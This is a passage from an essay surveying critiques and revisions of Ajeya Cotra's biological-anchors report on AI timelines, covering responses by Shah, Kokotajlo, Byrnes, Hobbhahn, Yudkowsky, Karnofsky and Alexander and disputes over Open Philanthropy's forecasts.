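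Two of the changes lowered the estimated compute needed for transformative AI. Shah dropped the genome anchor because he didn't expect a network with so few parameters to follow the usual scaling laws. He also put 30% on short horizons, 40% on medium and only 10% on long. He argued that even if a scientist needs a full working year to produce one useful result, that is 2,000 hours, or about 7 million seconds, near the bottom of the long-horizon range of 1 million to 1 billion seconds.

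His other changes made his date later. If a project costs ten times as much as its final training run, a $1 billion run in 2025 would mean a $10 billion project, about 40% of Google's yearly research budget at the time. Shah thought that was too much to expect within five years. He also expected delays while developers made the systems reliable and got them to do what people intended, and perhaps a public backlash. His median was about 2055, slightly later than Cotra's, although he thought training would need less computation.

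Daniel Kokotajlo, who was researching AI timelines at the Center on Long-Term Risk, thought Cotra had treated the two ends of her distribution unequally. She had cut the low end, reasoning that some company would already have built a transformative model if it took so little compute. Kokotajlo answered that the AI boom of 2020 was smaller than one would expect if one more order of magnitude of compute were enough, but much bigger than one would expect if fifteen more were needed, so the same evidence should count against the high end too. He also noted that GPT-3 had only about a thousandth as many parameters as the brain has synapses.

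Cotra told readers who thought a brain-sized GPT might be transformative to put more weight on the short-horizon anchor. She gave that anchor and the lifetime anchor a combined weight of 25% in her best guess and 50% in her aggressive forecast. An Open Philanthropy intern later added a separate anchor for a model with GPT-3's horizon and scaling behaviour, but did not change Cotra's best guess.

Cotra had assumed that doubling the horizon length doubles the data needed for training, and another commenter asked why the relationship should be linear. She agreed that this was "a big deal" and said her uncertainty about it had led her to give more weight both to short horizons and to requirements above every anchor. As a clean test, she suggested adding a blank frame after every frame of an Atari game, which she predicted would double the training compute.

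Another commenter estimated how much compute developers could save by training a larger model on a short-horizon task before moving it to a long-horizon one. For a task with a horizon seven orders of magnitude longer, the saving was only a little over one order of magnitude. The commenter called the calculation "bogus" because it assumed that the same scaling law held for both tasks. By that estimate, though, training on long-horizon tasks would still take a lot of compute, even after pretraining.

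### A model for everyone to adjust

LessWrong's users review and vote on each year's posts about a year later. Cotra's draft was among the 2020 posts, and the February 2022 announcements of the voting results and the prizes both linked to it. Aldred lists a comment that Kokotajlo wrote for this review under *Draft report on AI timelines*. In it, Kokotajlo called the report "the best thing that's ever been written about AI timelines".

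He compared Cotra's framework to the models climate scientists use. He considered a proper model better than extending a temperature graph, listing factors that might push temperatures up or down, or polling people with loosely relevant credentials, and better than the equivalent methods in AI forecasting. Cotra had separated the quantities that determine the date, so that a forecaster could argue about each one.

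Kokotajlo therefore objected to readers who treated Cotra's result as one forecast among several. Suppose a reader gets 2050 from her model and 2036 from extrapolating economic growth. The average is 2043, but the reader can't learn from it whether training needs less computation than Cotra thought or whether companies will spend more. Kokotajlo wanted everyone to start with her model and change its inputs, adding new parts where necessary. Someone who thinks data is the bottleneck, for example, could move the requirements distribution upwards and replace the trend in algorithms with a trend in data collection.

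This flexibility helps readers locate a disagreement but doesn't help much in settling it. Climate modellers can check their equations against physics and past temperatures, but nobody in 2020 could check a distribution over the compute needed to train a system that didn't exist. One commenter on the draft admired the effort but wasn't appreciably changing their views because of it. They argued that brains and deep learning run different kinds of algorithm, so matching them along some axis was unlikely to mean much.

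### What a trillion times more compute would buy

Kokotajlo read the report several times and started several documents listing his disagreements. Most of the disagreements hardly changed the date. For example, assuming that hardware prices would fall at their historical rate moved the median only to about 2045. His disagreement with the requirements distribution mattered far more, so he dropped the rest and wrote about that one.

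In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* ("OOM" stands for order of magnitude), Kokotajlo (2021) asked readers to imagine that computers had become a trillion times faster in 2016. DeepMind and OpenAI would then have trained their largest models with 10³⁵ FLOP instead of 10²³. He described five projects that they or others might have tried by the end of 2020.

| Project | What developers would build | How they would use the compute |
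|---|---|---|
| OmegaStar | A brain-sized successor to AlphaStar | Training on some 30,000 video games, then on predicting text, images and video |
| Amp(GPT-7) | A language model with 10¹⁷ parameters that divides up tasks and calls itself on each part | Training, then 50,000 generations of selection among 50,000 such systems |
| Crystal Nights | A virtual world in which intelligence evolves | A search a million times cheaper than Cotra's evolution anchor |
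| Skunkworks | An automated engineering designer | Simulations given a million times more compute, with 1,000 variants of each design over 1,000 generations |
| Neuromorph | Simulated brains, roughly copied from a scan | Ten billion simulated years of brain activity at 10²⁵ FLOP each |

Crystal Nights depends on shortcuts that natural selection didn't have. Its designers could start with large-brained animals, reduce how much food big brains require, and place machines around the world that dispense food to any creature that solves a puzzle. The design for Amp(GPT-7) is the closest to how AI has since developed. Its language model would search the web, write code, check facts, leave notes for itself and hand parts of a job to other copies. AI agents now work in much the same way with vastly smaller models, though they haven't yet transformed the economy in Cotra's sense.

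Kokotajlo then asked how likely it was that at least one such project would produce transformative AI within the five years. Cotra's distribution has its median at roughly 10³⁵ FLOP, so her answer would be about 50%. His was 90%, and he said it would have been 99% if he hadn't allowed for other people's views and for things he had missed.

Kokotajlo translated this into years by scaling up Cotra's probabilities. If a reader puts 80% of the probability below 10³⁵ FLOP instead of 50%, everything below that point is multiplied by 1.6. The date to which Cotra gave 30%, shortly after 2040, then gets 48%, so the median moves about ten years earlier. With Kokotajlo's own 90%, the multiplier is 1.8 and the median is about 2040. He thought this understated the effect, because it leaves an artificial cliff in the distribution at 10³⁵ FLOP.

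This is also why he came to call the medium-horizon and long-horizon anchors soft upper bounds. The medium-horizon median, 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, is just under his threshold of 10³⁵, and the long-horizon median is a thousand times above that threshold. If 10³⁵ FLOP is 90% likely to be enough, developers are unlikely to need as much as the long-horizon median, and even the medium-horizon median is close to the most they should need.

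### Objections to the thought experiment

Shah objected to Neuromorph on the grounds that nobody had done the same with a worm. The nematode *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and simulating 100 worms for a day each, over 100 generations, would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and cost around $3. Kokotajlo replied that worms may be harder to simulate per neuron, because their genes can specify each neuron individually, which human genes can't do. Shah pointed out that even if worms were a hundred times harder, the simulation would cost only $300. Kokotajlo conceded that Neuromorph was the least promising of the five projects, but kept his estimate for it above 50%. On the other projects, Shah relied on Cotra's arguments that engineers rarely outdo evolution, that the brain took a lot of resources to evolve, and that reproducing it with 2020 technology could well take more than twelve extra orders of magnitude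 of compute.

A later reviewer of *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* liked the reversed question but complained that the numbers were hard to interpret. Readers could not tell, for example, what abilities 50,000 generations would produce, or whether 1,600 would do just as well. Kokotajlo said he had left out the arguments from scaling trends, partly for length and partly because he was uneasy about sketching designs for general AI in public. His reasons are understandable, but without those arguments the 90% estimate depends on readers sharing his reaction to the list.

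Joe Carlsmith, whose estimate of the brain's computation Cotra had used, put 65% on twelve extra orders of magnitude of compute being enough and 25% on six. Kokotajlo didn't think this was crazy. He guessed that it implied even odds at about ten, entered that in Tom Davidson's 2023 model, and got a 50% chance of an AI-driven "singularity" by 2033. Kokotajlo's own rescaling method, applied to Cotra's curve, would turn Carlsmith's 65% into a median in the mid-2040s. Much of the difference between the two dates therefore comes from Davidson's assumptions about the speed of progress, including AI that speeds up AI research, rather than from the requirements distribution that Kokotajlo had singled out.

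Shimi, Collman and Perret argued in a review that the thought experiment mattered mainly if developers could get twelve more orders of magnitude of compute soon. One of LessWrong's organisers thought this an unfair reading. A commenter made the related point that showing a trillion dollars would pay for something is no evidence that a million would. Kokotajlo answered that evidence against very high compute requirements should raise the probability of all the lower ones in proportion. If that is right, a reader who raises the probability that twelve more orders of magnitude would be enough from 50% to 80% should also raise Cotra's 18% probability of transformative AI by 2036 to about 29%.

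Another participant used two coins to show that this doesn't follow. You score 1 if the first coin lands heads, 2 if it lands tails and the second lands heads, and 3 if both land tails. The chances are 50%, 25% and 25%. You then learn that the second coin landed heads, which rules out 3. Scaling up the other two would give 67% and 33%, but the right answer is 50% each, because the second flip doesn't affect the first. Similarly, suppose someone expects transformative AI to need little compute only if several methods combine unexpectedly well. They would learn little about whether the methods will do so from a demonstration that 10³⁵ FLOP is enough. The participant thought the right adjustment at the low end was somewhere between full rescaling and none, which would put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 between 18% and 29%.

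Kokotajlo accepted that rescaling needs an argument, and offered another argument that doesn't depend on rescaling. Someone who gives an 80% probability that twelve orders of magnitude would be enough, but a very low probability that six would be, must put most of their probability in a narrow band between the two. He thought nobody knew enough to be that precise, and suggested at least 50% by nine orders of magnitude and at least 25% by six, which is also Carlsmith's figure.

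### Byrnes and the price of one upbringing

Steven Byrnes, a researcher on brain-like AI, disliked Cotra's genome anchor, which matched the genome with a network's trained parameters. He instead compared the genome to the few settings that researchers adjust between training runs, and compared the whole training of a modern network to the brain's one long run of continuous learning, which lasts about a billion seconds. His alternative implied that training would take much less compute.

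Byrnes multiplied the compute for one upbringing by the number of attempts, as Roodman did. He guessed 10 to 100 attempts, "not based on anything in particular", though he noted that OpenAI seemed to have trained the largest GPT-3 only once, after choosing its settings on smaller models. Another commenter calculated that Byrnes's guess would give even odds of transformative AI by about 2035 if Cotra's other assumptions were unchanged.

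Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, also considered whether developers could split such an upbringing among many machines. For example, ten copies of a model might each spend an hour on a different activity, and a developer would then combine what they had learned into one model, as if it had done all ten in turn. Byrnes cautiously assumed that brain-like learning doesn't allow this, so developers would have to run a single copy faster. At 100 times human speed, 32 years of experience would still take only about four months.

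Cotra's lifetime anchor was once much closer to Byrnes's view. In a version she presented before the release, it assumed roughly one human lifetime of computation. She later raised it to about a thousand lifetimes because one seemed much less likely to be enough. Byrnes gives a reason to lower it again, but only for developers who have a brain-like learning algorithm. Nobody had one in 2020, and the requirements distribution covers only that year's methods. Knowing that such an algorithm would take little compute to train isn't enough to predict when somebody will find it.

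### Hobbhahn's new settings

Marius Hobbhahn, another solicited reviewer, had meant to enter his revision in the Future Fund's contest. He posted it in November 2022, listing the parameters he would change. He said he had collected his disagreements before seeing how they would change the dates, and would have argued for later dates if that had been the result. The "best guess" below is his adjustment of Cotra's model, while the "personal view" adds his uncertainty about events outside the model, such as wars, pandemics and economic shocks.

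| Input or result | Aggressive | Best guess | Personal view | Cotra, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years for algorithms to halve the compute needed | 1–1.3 | 1.3–1.6 | 1.3–1.6 | 2–3.5 |
| Years for compute per dollar to double | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Model's computation relative to the brain's | 0.1 times | 0.3 times | 0.6 times | 10 times |
| Lifetime anchor | 16% | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Short horizon | 40% | 24% | 30% | 20% |
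| Medium horizon | 20% | 35% | 31% | 30% |
| Long horizon | 10% | 17% | 13% | 15% |
| Genome anchor | 1% | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| Evolution anchor | 3% | 3% | 5% | 10% |
| 10% chance by | Before 2025 | 2025 | 2028 | 2032 |
| 50% chance by | 2032 | 2036 | 2041 | 2052 |
| 75% chance by | 2038 | 2052 | 2058 | 2085 |

Differences in the anchor weights explain little of the move to 2036, although the weights drew most of the early criticism. Cotra put 65% on the medium-horizon anchor and those requiring less compute, and Hobbhahn's best guess puts 70% on the same anchors. Both leave 10% for the possibility that more compute is needed than any anchor estimates.

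The assumption about the brain matters much more. Cotra thought a transformative model would need ten times the brain's computation, while Hobbhahn's best guess was about a third of the brain's computation, or 1.5 orders of magnitude less than Cotra's figure. In Cotra's formula, a model that does less computation also has fewer parameters and needs less data, so the computation needed for training falls by about 2.7 orders of magnitude. At her rates of progress, that alone moves the medium-horizon date from 2046 to about 2039. Hobbhahn also assumed faster progress in algorithms and slightly slower progress in hardware, which would move the date to about 2042 without the change to the brain figure. Together, the two changes give 2036, the same as his median.

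The forecast is uncomfortably sensitive to the conversion from brains to machines. Shah pointed out in 2020 that someone doing this exercise in 1980 would have started with the same figure for the brain, so the conversion has to account for all the progress since then. Cotra based it partly on whether AlphaStar seemed about as sophisticated as a bee. The comparison could, as she argued, rule out errors of ten orders of magnitude, but it could hardly rule out an error of one or two.

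Hobbhahn also thought the model's forecast was too narrow, because it used single fixed values for the rates of hardware and algorithmic progress. He wanted distributions that could change over time, and widened his personal forecast by hand to compensate. Cotra had already agreed in the 2020 comments that algorithmic progress needed a wide range, and had called this one of the most important directions for further work. Later measurements of algorithmic progress supported Hobbhahn's faster rates over hers.

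His dates are for when somebody could train such a model. He allowed up to four more years for engineering and economic effects, though he thought AI could become dangerous well before it was transformative. In December 2023 he added a note saying that even his aggressive forecast now looked too slow, and that his median was 2030 or earlier. He explained that this median was for artificial general intelligence (AGI), so it isn't quite a revision of the 2036 figure, which was for transformative AI. He was "mostly confused" about when the economic transformation would follow AGI.

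### From Cotra's spreadsheet to AI 2027

Kokotajlo went on to lead *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon surpass people. A LessWrong user later recalled a 2022 talk in which he argued for ten-year timelines and said he stood on Cotra's shoulders. Kokotajlo confirmed that he saw his work as building on hers. He recalled going through her spreadsheet at the time, changing each parameter to what he thought was more accurate, and getting a median of about 2030. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, also names her report as one of the predecessors of its current model. One commenter saw a more specific resemblance, in that both forecasts estimate the available compute by considering who makes it, how they make it, and who will pay for it.

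But Kokotajlo had stopped using much of what made the report distinctive. After Yudkowsky attacked the method, Kokotajlo wrote that he threw out the six anchors and entered his own distribution over training compute, informed by the anchors among other things. He kept Cotra's way of turning such a distribution into dates.

One critic found it "quite weird" to give Cotra credit for models that the critic thought were obviously not built on hers. Another asked why Kokotajlo didn't admit that the intuition came first and the parameters afterwards, if the same method could produce either 2030 or 2050. Kokotajlo replied that, as far as he could tell, playing with the model had changed his intuitions, not the reverse. He agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe, and said he used the model openly as a tool for stating and refining his own judgement.

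A defender of the framework compared it to the Drake equation, which multiplies several factors to estimate the number of civilisations in the galaxy. Drake's original inputs gave a range from a thousand to a hundred million, but nobody blames the equation for that. The defender thought Cotra had likewise chosen bad values for a sound model. The comparison also lends considerable support to the critics, since writing down the Drake equation didn't make the number of civilisations any easier to estimate.

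## Yudkowsky's objection that biological estimates carry no information

Kokotajlo, Byrnes and Hobbhahn changed Cotra's inputs but kept some version of her calculation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and had been writing about the future of AI since the 1990s, thought people should discard it. He made this case in December 2021 in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*, an essay written as a dialogue. In it he argues with Moravec in 1988, an anonymous forecaster around 2006, a character called OpenPhil, and a heckler named Humbali who keeps asking him to be humbler. Yudkowsky invented OpenPhil's lines, which became a point of dispute.

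### The argument in five steps

Without the dialogue, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Others had tried it before. Moravec used the retina to estimate that a brain performs 10¹³ operations per second. He expected supercomputers to match that by about 2010, and human-level AI to follow. The computers arrived in 2008, but the AI didn't. Kurzweil calculated in 2001 that a $1,000 computer would match the brain in 2023. Around 2006 somebody on the internet added up the computation in every brain that preceded modern humans, got about 10⁴³ operations, and concluded that AI was a long way off.
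2. The date depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power AI takes at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the available computing power.
3. Biology can't fill the gap, because brains and machines use computation so differently. A brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody expects AI to arrive once computers can draw 20 watts.
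4. Knowledge keeps growing, so researchers will find cheaper methods before anyone can afford to train a brain-sized network by brute force.
5. AI forecasts tend to land about 30 years ahead, whenever people make them. Yudkowsky credits this rule to the writer Charles Platt. Cotra, writing in 2020, got 2050.

Yudkowsky illustrated the second step with a joke law that the IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could calculate the date of the disaster without knowing what IQ it takes today. He thought that estimating that IQ in several ways and combining the answers wouldn't help, and he saw Cotra's anchors the same way.

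He based the fourth step on the history of AI. In Moravec's day a programmer wrote a chess program and ran it, and hardly anybody used much computation for training. In 2007 the winning entry in the million-dollar Netflix Prize contest averaged the predictions of 107 separate models, because nobody knew how to use the extra computation to make one better model. Moravec therefore couldn't have foreseen that training would come to take most of the computation. Cotra had corrected this omission, but Yudkowsky expected the next change to be just as hard to foresee.

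He also applied her assumptions to the past. If algorithms halve the necessary computation every two to three years, they became about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. So a researcher using 2006 methods should have been able to match any deep learning result from 2021 with 50 times the computation. That seems absurd, since researchers in 2006 were only just learning to train networks with more than a few layers.

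Cotra answered this in the comments. Her "requirement" for a given year assumes a team of good researchers with two to five years to work on the problem, who can buy as much computation as they like at that year's prices and can invent some of what is missing. She thought such a team could have matched GPT's performance a couple of years early with somewhat more computation, and AlphaGo's several years early with significantly more, though she wasn't sure of the ratios. Her definition weakens the backtest, but it also makes the assumption very hard to check, because nobody can observe what a hypothetical team would have invented.

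### Uninformative, or too late?

The OpenPhil character in Yudkowsky's dialogue makes a good objection to his case. If Cotra's calculation tells us nothing, it is unclear how he can know that her dates are too late. That claim seems to require that brute force would work with roughly the compute she estimated, and that a method needing less compute will be found first. But Yudkowsky also doubted that brute force would work.

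Yudkowsky conceded that there was "some justice" in this and split his position into two claims. He now said that the biological method provides very little information about when AI will arrive. Separately, he thought, from his own understanding of AI, that Cotra's dates were too late.

These claims need different evidence. If transformative AI arrives in 2030, that will support the second claim but provide little evidence about the first, since a worthless method can give a date that is too early or too late. If a version of Cotra's model with better inputs turns out to be accurate, that will count against the first claim without refuting the second.

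For readers who insisted on using biology, Yudkowsky offered an argument for earlier dates. He argued that researchers in 1960 knew so little that, even with an unlimited computer, their quickest route to AI might have been to rerun evolution, which would take 10⁴³ operations. By 2020 they had gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a neural network's parameters, which he thought had reduced the computation needed by about ten orders of magnitude. More knowledge should bring it closer to the computation needed to run one brain. Yudkowsky called this "nothing but a clever argument" and didn't recommend using it to predict dates. Kokotajlo replied that Cotra's framework already worked this way.

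Humbali also argues that Yudkowsky, being more confident than Open Philanthropy, should spread out his probabilities to allow for being wrong, which would move his median later. Yudkowsky replies that a forecaster with a median 50,000 years away has an even wider distribution, but is also about 99% sure that AI won't arrive in the next thousand years, which is itself a very confident claim. A reader added that moving probability from the peak of Cotra's distribution, around 2050, to the next few years would make the distribution both less confident and earlier. So general uncertainty gives no reason to prefer late dates. Yudkowsky said explicitly that Open Philanthropy did not argue like Humbali.

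### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky answered on 23 December 2021 in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He wrote that Cotra's method was the biggest influence on his timelines apart from his trust in other people's views. He thought Yudkowsky had mostly attacked assumptions that Cotra didn't make.

In the dialogue, OpenPhil says that the current paradigm will "in all probability" produce AGI. Karnofsky quoted a section of the report titled "What if TAI is developed through a different path?", in which Cotra wrote that once one route is affordable, somebody may well build transformative AI "through that route or any cheaper route". She applied this even to an AI paradigm that doesn't descend from modern machine learning. She added that each anchor stood for both the route she described and a broad range of unknown routes of similar difficulty.

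By this reasoning her probabilities should be too low, and some of her technical advisers thought they were. But she listed other distortions that made them too high, and settled on treating the result as a rough central estimate. Karnofsky also quoted her caveat that the model estimates only when the computation will be affordable. (He had recently defended reading the report as a set of bounds, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.)

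These passages show that the OpenPhil character in the dialogue represents Cotra poorly. They don't refute the objection, because a method that needs less compute makes her date too late only if the method that needs more would work. Yudkowsky suspected that it wouldn't. He guessed that if developers scaled up the exact GPT design to the size of a brain, it would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Karnofsky thought that something "not too far off" that design was a strong contender, and called this view "tentative and probably true". He was right that he and Yudkowsky disagreed here about a matter of fact, and that Yudkowsky had spent little of his essay on it.

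Karnofsky's answer to the comparison with watts is the strongest part of his reply. He said he would take a forecast based on power use seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more power and no better measure were available. AI would also have to show insect-like abilities at about an insect's power consumption, and begin to see and recognise speech as its consumption came within a few orders of magnitude of a human brain's. He thought computation met these conditions. This answers the charge that comparing computation is as silly as comparing watts, though the step from insects to people is still a guess.

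He also doubted that a new paradigm would take over by 2040. Deep learning had been the main source of breakthroughs for almost a decade. He thought researchers may have changed approach more often before 2012 because they were making less progress.

In response to Platt's law, Karnofsky pointed out that his own median was 40 years away, and that several people who used Cotra's analysis had medians of 15 years or less. He also denied that resembling Moravec's forecast was embarrassing. In 1988, most people would have said that human-level AI was nowhere close. If it arrives around 2060, as Karnofsky then expected, Moravec's forecast of 2010 to 2020 was impressively good for its time, and it was even better if AI arrives earlier, as Yudkowsky expected.

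Karnofsky conceded that he would have given Moravec a later date in 1990, partly because he thinks dramatic claims carry a burden of proof. He also conceded that Cotra's report should not change the mind of anyone who has independent reasons to expect AI soon. A commenter argued that the burden of proof reverses when deciding what to do, because someone who prepares early for AI that comes late is better off than someone who prepares late for AI that comes early.

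### The best comments on each side

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, restated the general argument. He wrote that evolution and human researchers both search a huge space of possible designs but take different paths through it. A forecaster who uses the computation needed for one path to predict the computation needed for the other therefore has to show that the two are connected. Karnofsky replied that a difference between two processes doesn't refute the guess that the second will need no more computation than the first. Another commenter denied that the paths were independent, arguing that deep learning is partly an attempt to reverse-engineer the brain.

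Shimi's argument works against using the evolution estimate as a median, because saying that AI will need about as much computation as evolution used assumes that the two searches are similar. Karnofsky's weaker claim assumes only that engineers search at least as well as natural selection.

Carl Shulman, a researcher with links to both Open Philanthropy and Yudkowsky's institute, wrote the most popular comment. He argued that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude while the number of people working on AI had grown by only a few, so computing power explained more of the progress and deserved more of a forecaster's attention. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment, asked whether the chess-style search methods of the past could match AlphaGo with any reasonable amount of extra hardware. Mark Xu suggested that extra computation improves every algorithm within a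 certain range, after which returns diminish steeply. In his view, new algorithms mostly extend that range, so researchers tend to find them once the hardware to exploit them exists.

Paul Christiano had some data on this from chess. The program Fritz won the world computer championship in 1995. Modern software would have won the same event with about a fiftieth of the computation, and modern hardware would have cut the cost more than a thousandfold. By that measure hardware mattered more, but software looks far more important if the target is the playing strength of 2015, because nobody can scale the old programs up that far. The example partly supports both sides. Hardware predicts progress well as long as current methods can reach the target, and nobody in 2021 knew whether they could reach transformative AI.

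Christiano also disputed the account of Moravec, the main example of the trick failing. Moravec had written that a humanlike computer would cost $10 million before 2010 and $1,000 by 2030, and Christiano read him as expecting the big effects of AI sometime between those years. Others found a passage in Moravec's book about "human equivalence in 40 years", which would be 2028. If they are right, Moravec's date has not passed yet, and neither has Kurzweil's date for human-level AI. The clearest failed forecast in the essay is Yudkowsky's own prediction, made as a teenager in 1999, of superhuman AI in 2020. One commenter thought that anybody who says a method "never works" should compare it with another way of forecasting. LessWrong's Oliver Habryka disagreed, and found it useful to learn that a method was bad even if the critic had no substitute.

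Matthew Barnett tested Platt's law on a collection of past forecasts. A straight line fitted to all of them didn't match the law well, and would have predicted a date more than 30 years away for Cotra. When he dropped every forecast later than 2100, a cutoff he admitted was arbitrary, the fit improved and the median forecast was 25 years ahead. Shimi considered the law the least important part of the essay, which seems right. It has also become a weaker criticism of Cotra since 2022, when she moved her median to 2040, only 18 years away.

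The comment that most impressed Karnofsky came from a reader who had built tests for language models. The reader argued that computation is useless without suitable data and training environments, and that nobody knew what data would teach a machine general intelligence. Karnofsky called this one of the most compelling objections to the report, and stronger than the points Yudkowsky had concentrated on.

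### Alexander's verdict in 2022

In his February 2022 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander explained Yudkowsky's objection by imagining a Victorian scientist who wants to predict when ships will travel through space. The moon travels through space, so the scientist extrapolates the growing length of ships until they are as big as the moon, and gets 2052, a date Alexander admitted he had fudged the numbers to reach. The scientist's mistake is to track size when the obstacle is that nobody understands rockets.

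Alexander then weakened his own analogy by pointing out that in AI, computation can to some extent replace understanding. A programmer with enough computation could search every possible game of Go. A better algorithm does with less computation what was already possible in principle, and Cotra had included algorithmic progress in her model.

He found two of Yudkowsky's arguments persuasive: that biology is the wrong place to look for an anchor, and that sudden changes of method are more realistic than smooth progress. But he thought both mostly added uncertainty. He was less sure about Yudkowsky's claim that the report's dates were too late, because Yudkowsky's own example, Moravec, had erred in the opposite direction by expecting AI too soon.

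Two arguments in Cotra's favour influenced Alexander most. Christiano had compared evolved designs with human ones and found that the evolved ones were usually better by a few orders of magnitude, a margin that a wide forecast can cover. Shulman's account suggested that the right methods appear once the hardware is ready. Alexander concluded that his update on reading the report was not "literally zero", so he rejected the claim that the method is uninformative. His views hardly changed, however, because the report agreed with what he already believed. He saw no way to update towards Yudkowsky, who had refused to name a year and had offered him, as Alexander put it, a black box with "EARLY" written on it.

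### Did a new method arrive?

Four years later, Alexander revisited the dispute in a post on Astral Codex Ten and concluded that no paradigm shift had come. The closest candidate was test-time compute, which means letting a model do more computation while it answers, usually by writing out its reasoning. Alexander treated this as a "kink" around 2024 in the length of tasks models could complete. He thought it was probably too small to matter on a scale of many orders of magnitude, and it affected something Cotra wasn't measuring.

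He nevertheless thought that Yudkowsky's reasoning for earlier dates had been sound. Yudkowsky had argued that either deep learning would succeed quickly or somebody would replace it during the 30 years it needed, and that both possibilities pointed to a date before 2050. Alexander thought deep learning was succeeding quickly, though this remains a judgement about the direction of progress until transformative AI arrives. The argument also omits the possibility that deep learning stalls and nobody finds a replacement for decades.

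A LessWrong user replied that test-time compute was exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. The user argued that each of OpenAI's main GPT models up to GPT-4 had used about a hundred times the training compute of the one before, but that GPT-5 had probably used at most ten times as much as GPT-4. Progress had continued anyway, so something other than bigger training runs was driving it. A commenter answered that test-time compute had provided about two years of progress at almost no cost, but that a model that reasons for long enough soon costs more than hiring a person. On that view, developers can't keep scaling up test-time compute as they did training compute.

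Both sides were using a stricter test than the one in Yudkowsky's original essay. He said that even a "relatively small" change within deep learning would make the calculation obsolete if it more than halved the computing power needed every two years. His example was mixture-of-experts, a design that many of the largest models now use, in which only part of the network processes each input. According to the figures Alexander used, algorithms have improved about threefold a year, much faster than doubling every two years. So the calculation failed by Yudkowsky's standard, roughly as he said it would, without any new paradigm.

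His guess that the GPT design would soon stop improving seems to have held up less well. That guess was his main reason for doubting that the expensive route would work at all. Alexander reports that the scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and training, have mostly held. Nobody has run the exact test Yudkowsky described, because developers have added so much to the design since 2021.

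Alexander's best evidence that the method is informative is that a successor to Cotra's model gives a date of about 2030 with recent data on the speed of progress. If the method were worthless, correcting the inputs shouldn't improve its estimate. But 2030 only matches what many forecasters now believe, and nobody can yet check it against what happens.

The LessWrong user wasn't persuaded, and explained why with an estimate of the number of car dealerships in the United States. Suppose an estimate multiplies five quantities and each is wrong by a factor of two, in random directions. The errors partly cancel, and the typical error in orders of magnitude is

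0.3 × √5 ≈ 0.67

This is a factor of between four and five, which is good for a guess made without collecting any data. But the calculation works only if every quantity is about right. If one of them has nothing to do with the answer, the product is worthless, however carefully somebody estimated the rest.

Alexander had defended Cotra by pointing out that her highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so removing them barely changes the median. The LessWrong user compared this to an economist whose growth forecast includes the Second Coming at one extreme and generous aliens at the other. Even if the two cancel out, a prime minister who read the forecast would start to doubt the middle as well. The user thought the nematodes in the evolution anchor should have raised the same doubt about Cotra's other estimates. That is a fair reason for suspicion, but it isn't evidence that the middle estimates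 were wrong, and Cotra had given reasons for each of them that a critic could examine.

One commenter had faced a smaller version of Cotra's problem. In 2015 the commenter's employer wanted an estimate of the 2025 market for carbon fibre in cars. Reasonable assumptions gave answers that differed by more than three orders of magnitude, so the commenter explained this in the introduction and, instead of giving a number, drew a flowchart of how to respond to different events. Open Philanthropy could have commissioned something similar, but a flowchart wouldn't have settled the decision it had to make about how much to spend on AI risk compared with other causes.

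### The charge of institutional conformity

In the discussion of that reply, Yudkowsky offered an explanation for Cotra's date that had little to do with biology. He wrote that any bureaucracy can get somebody to produce a 169-page report with equations and graphs, and that it will somehow pick a person who sincerely reaches a conclusion that doesn't shock it. He retold an old story about a retired engineer who fixes a machine with one chalk mark and bills the company $5 for making the mark and $495 for knowing where to put it, and he compared commissioning a long report to making the mark.

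In December 2025 he had already asked people to check this view of Open Philanthropy, in a thread called *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He wrote that the organisation's funding had followed two bad estimates, a median timeline of 30 years or more and a risk of AI catastrophe below 10%. He asked for evidence that anyone with shorter timelines or greater fears had controlled substantial money before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and said that evidence that Open Philanthropy had tolerated disagreement wouldn't count. He compared its public statements to a man in an expensive suit on a sinking ship telling the passengers that it has a 10% chance of going down within the week.

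One respondent, who had worked at a research centre that Open Philanthropy funded, agreed that about 30 years and about 10% fairly summarised Open Philanthropy's views around 2020. But the respondent thought those views had made little difference to grants for technical research, because people prefer to work on scenarios where AI comes soon, which they can influence most. The respondent had once asked somebody at Open Philanthropy for an opinion and got no answer, because the organisation didn't want its grantees to copy its beliefs.

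Another respondent thought that most AI safety money had gone to scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky's figures, and cited Karnofsky's 2016 statement about a 10% chance by 2036. Yudkowsky wasn't satisfied. He argued that because researchers know who pays them, a funder that tells them AI is probably far off and won't kill everyone will get back work that does more harm than good.

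A third person partly supported him, reporting that two people close to Open Philanthropy had said at a private talk in 2018 that they took short timelines seriously, but had asked everyone to keep this confidential. They feared convincing others that AI was important without convincing them that it was dangerous. If the account is accurate, readers at the time would have thought the people around Open Philanthropy expected AI later than some of those people did.

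The first respondent cited Davidson's model, which gave earlier dates than Cotra's, as evidence against a cover-up. Open Philanthropy published the model two months after ChatGPT's release, but it probably hadn't been waiting for such dates to become respectable. Its reports took more than a year to write and review, and a large, badly run organisation could hardly have changed course in two months.

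The charge is difficult to test. Cotra's probability for 2036 was 15%, close to what Karnofsky had written in 2016, so her report didn't surprise her employer. But the two figures would also be close if Karnofsky's first guess had been reasonable. Cotra later shortened her median timeline by ten years while still working there, which is some evidence against the theory that the institution determines the answer. A commenter on Alexander's retrospective admitted that such theories are worryingly hard to refute, but thought it fair to be more suspicious of a funder's forecasts than of independent ones. The commenter had once expected forecasters to have the opposite bias and choose early dates because they hoped to live to see AGI.

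### How much freedom the model left

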